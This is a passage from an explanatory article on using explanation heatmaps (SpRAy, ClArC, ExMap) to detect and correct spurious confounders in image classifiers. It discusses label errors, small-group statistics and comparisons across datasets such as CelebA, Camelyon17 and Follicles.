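Not all of the 11-point difference for RR-ClArC comes from wrong labels, since differences of seven to nine points also arose with almost perfect labels. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were wrong for only three of the 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with them and 79.6% with the true labels. On asymmetric Squares, seven labels were wrong, and P-ClArC fell from 85.2% to 76.2%.

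Much of this instability comes from choosing the final model. Delzer and Bender tried many settings and kept the one with the best average group accuracy on the validation images, but each group of exceptions had only two validation images. Changing one prediction moves that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5. The rare groups of Follicles had more validation images, but with SpRAy's labels the validation scores were no longer clearly related to the test scores.

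In CelebA Smiling, the wrong labels seem to have lowered accuracy mainly during model selection. RR-ClArC reached 57.0% with SpRAy's labels and 68.7% with the true ones. But one of the 20 candidates with the best validation scores would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels. The training labels were good enough to produce this candidate, but errors in the validation labels kept it from being chosen. Checking the validation labels by hand, which here would have meant 200 images, might therefore recover much of the loss.

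The best result on Follicles, 83.9%, came from Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which uses no group labels. CFKD alters images until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. CFKD still needs a teacher that knows the true class, which in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data.

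### Too rare, or too few?

Only ten serious faces had a bold watermark. If we treat them as a random sample, a recall of six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The study also trained just one network per dataset, all with the same architecture. Its results are good evidence that SpRAy can fail badly under these conditions, but the individual percentages could easily change with another ten images.

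Small groups are also hard for the method to separate. SpRAy's usual rule would link each map in a class of 500 to about six neighbours, so a group of ten is barely large enough to form a separate piece of the graph. The best t-SNE plots used perplexities between 10 and 70. At 70, most of the neighbours that influence where a map from such a group is placed must come from the majority.

Imbalance does not explain every failure. In asymmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy found nine of the ten exceptions among the tumour images, with two false alarms. It did much worse on the healthy images, which were evenly split between the hospitals, labelling about two thirds of them correctly when guessing would give half.

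Results from a larger dataset suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data. In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) clustered LRP heatmaps automatically and used the clusters as group labels for DFR. They tested this on CelebA with blond hair as the target and gender as the confounder, the combination for which Delzer and Bender got no usable labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% to 84.4%, close to the 86.9% that DFR reached with true labels. Blond men made up about 1% of the images clustered in *ExMap*, a similar share to that in the asymmetric version of the smaller study, but there were 182 of them instead of ten.

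The two experiments differ in other ways too. Chakraborty and colleagues used a larger network that had already been trained on ImageNet, and blond men made up 6% of the blond class in their data, compared with 2% in the other experiment. They also measured how well the repaired network performed rather than how accurate the labels were, and a repair can succeed with quite inaccurate labels. In their bird photographs, for example, the images used for retraining already had land and water backgrounds in equal numbers for each type of bird. Random groups would have preserved that balance on average, so DFR's worst-group scores of 92.5% with cluster labels and 92.1% with true ones are almost no evidence that the clusters were right.

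CelebA is a fairer test because the correlation between hair and gender remains in the images used for retraining. Even there, the heatmaps added little. Clustering the network's internal features without attribution gave 83.3%. *SAGE* (2026) also uses no heatmaps and clusters CLIP image features. Its clusters only partly match known confounders, and a match was harder to achieve for cats and dogs, possibly because the animals look so different that their appearance competes with the background.
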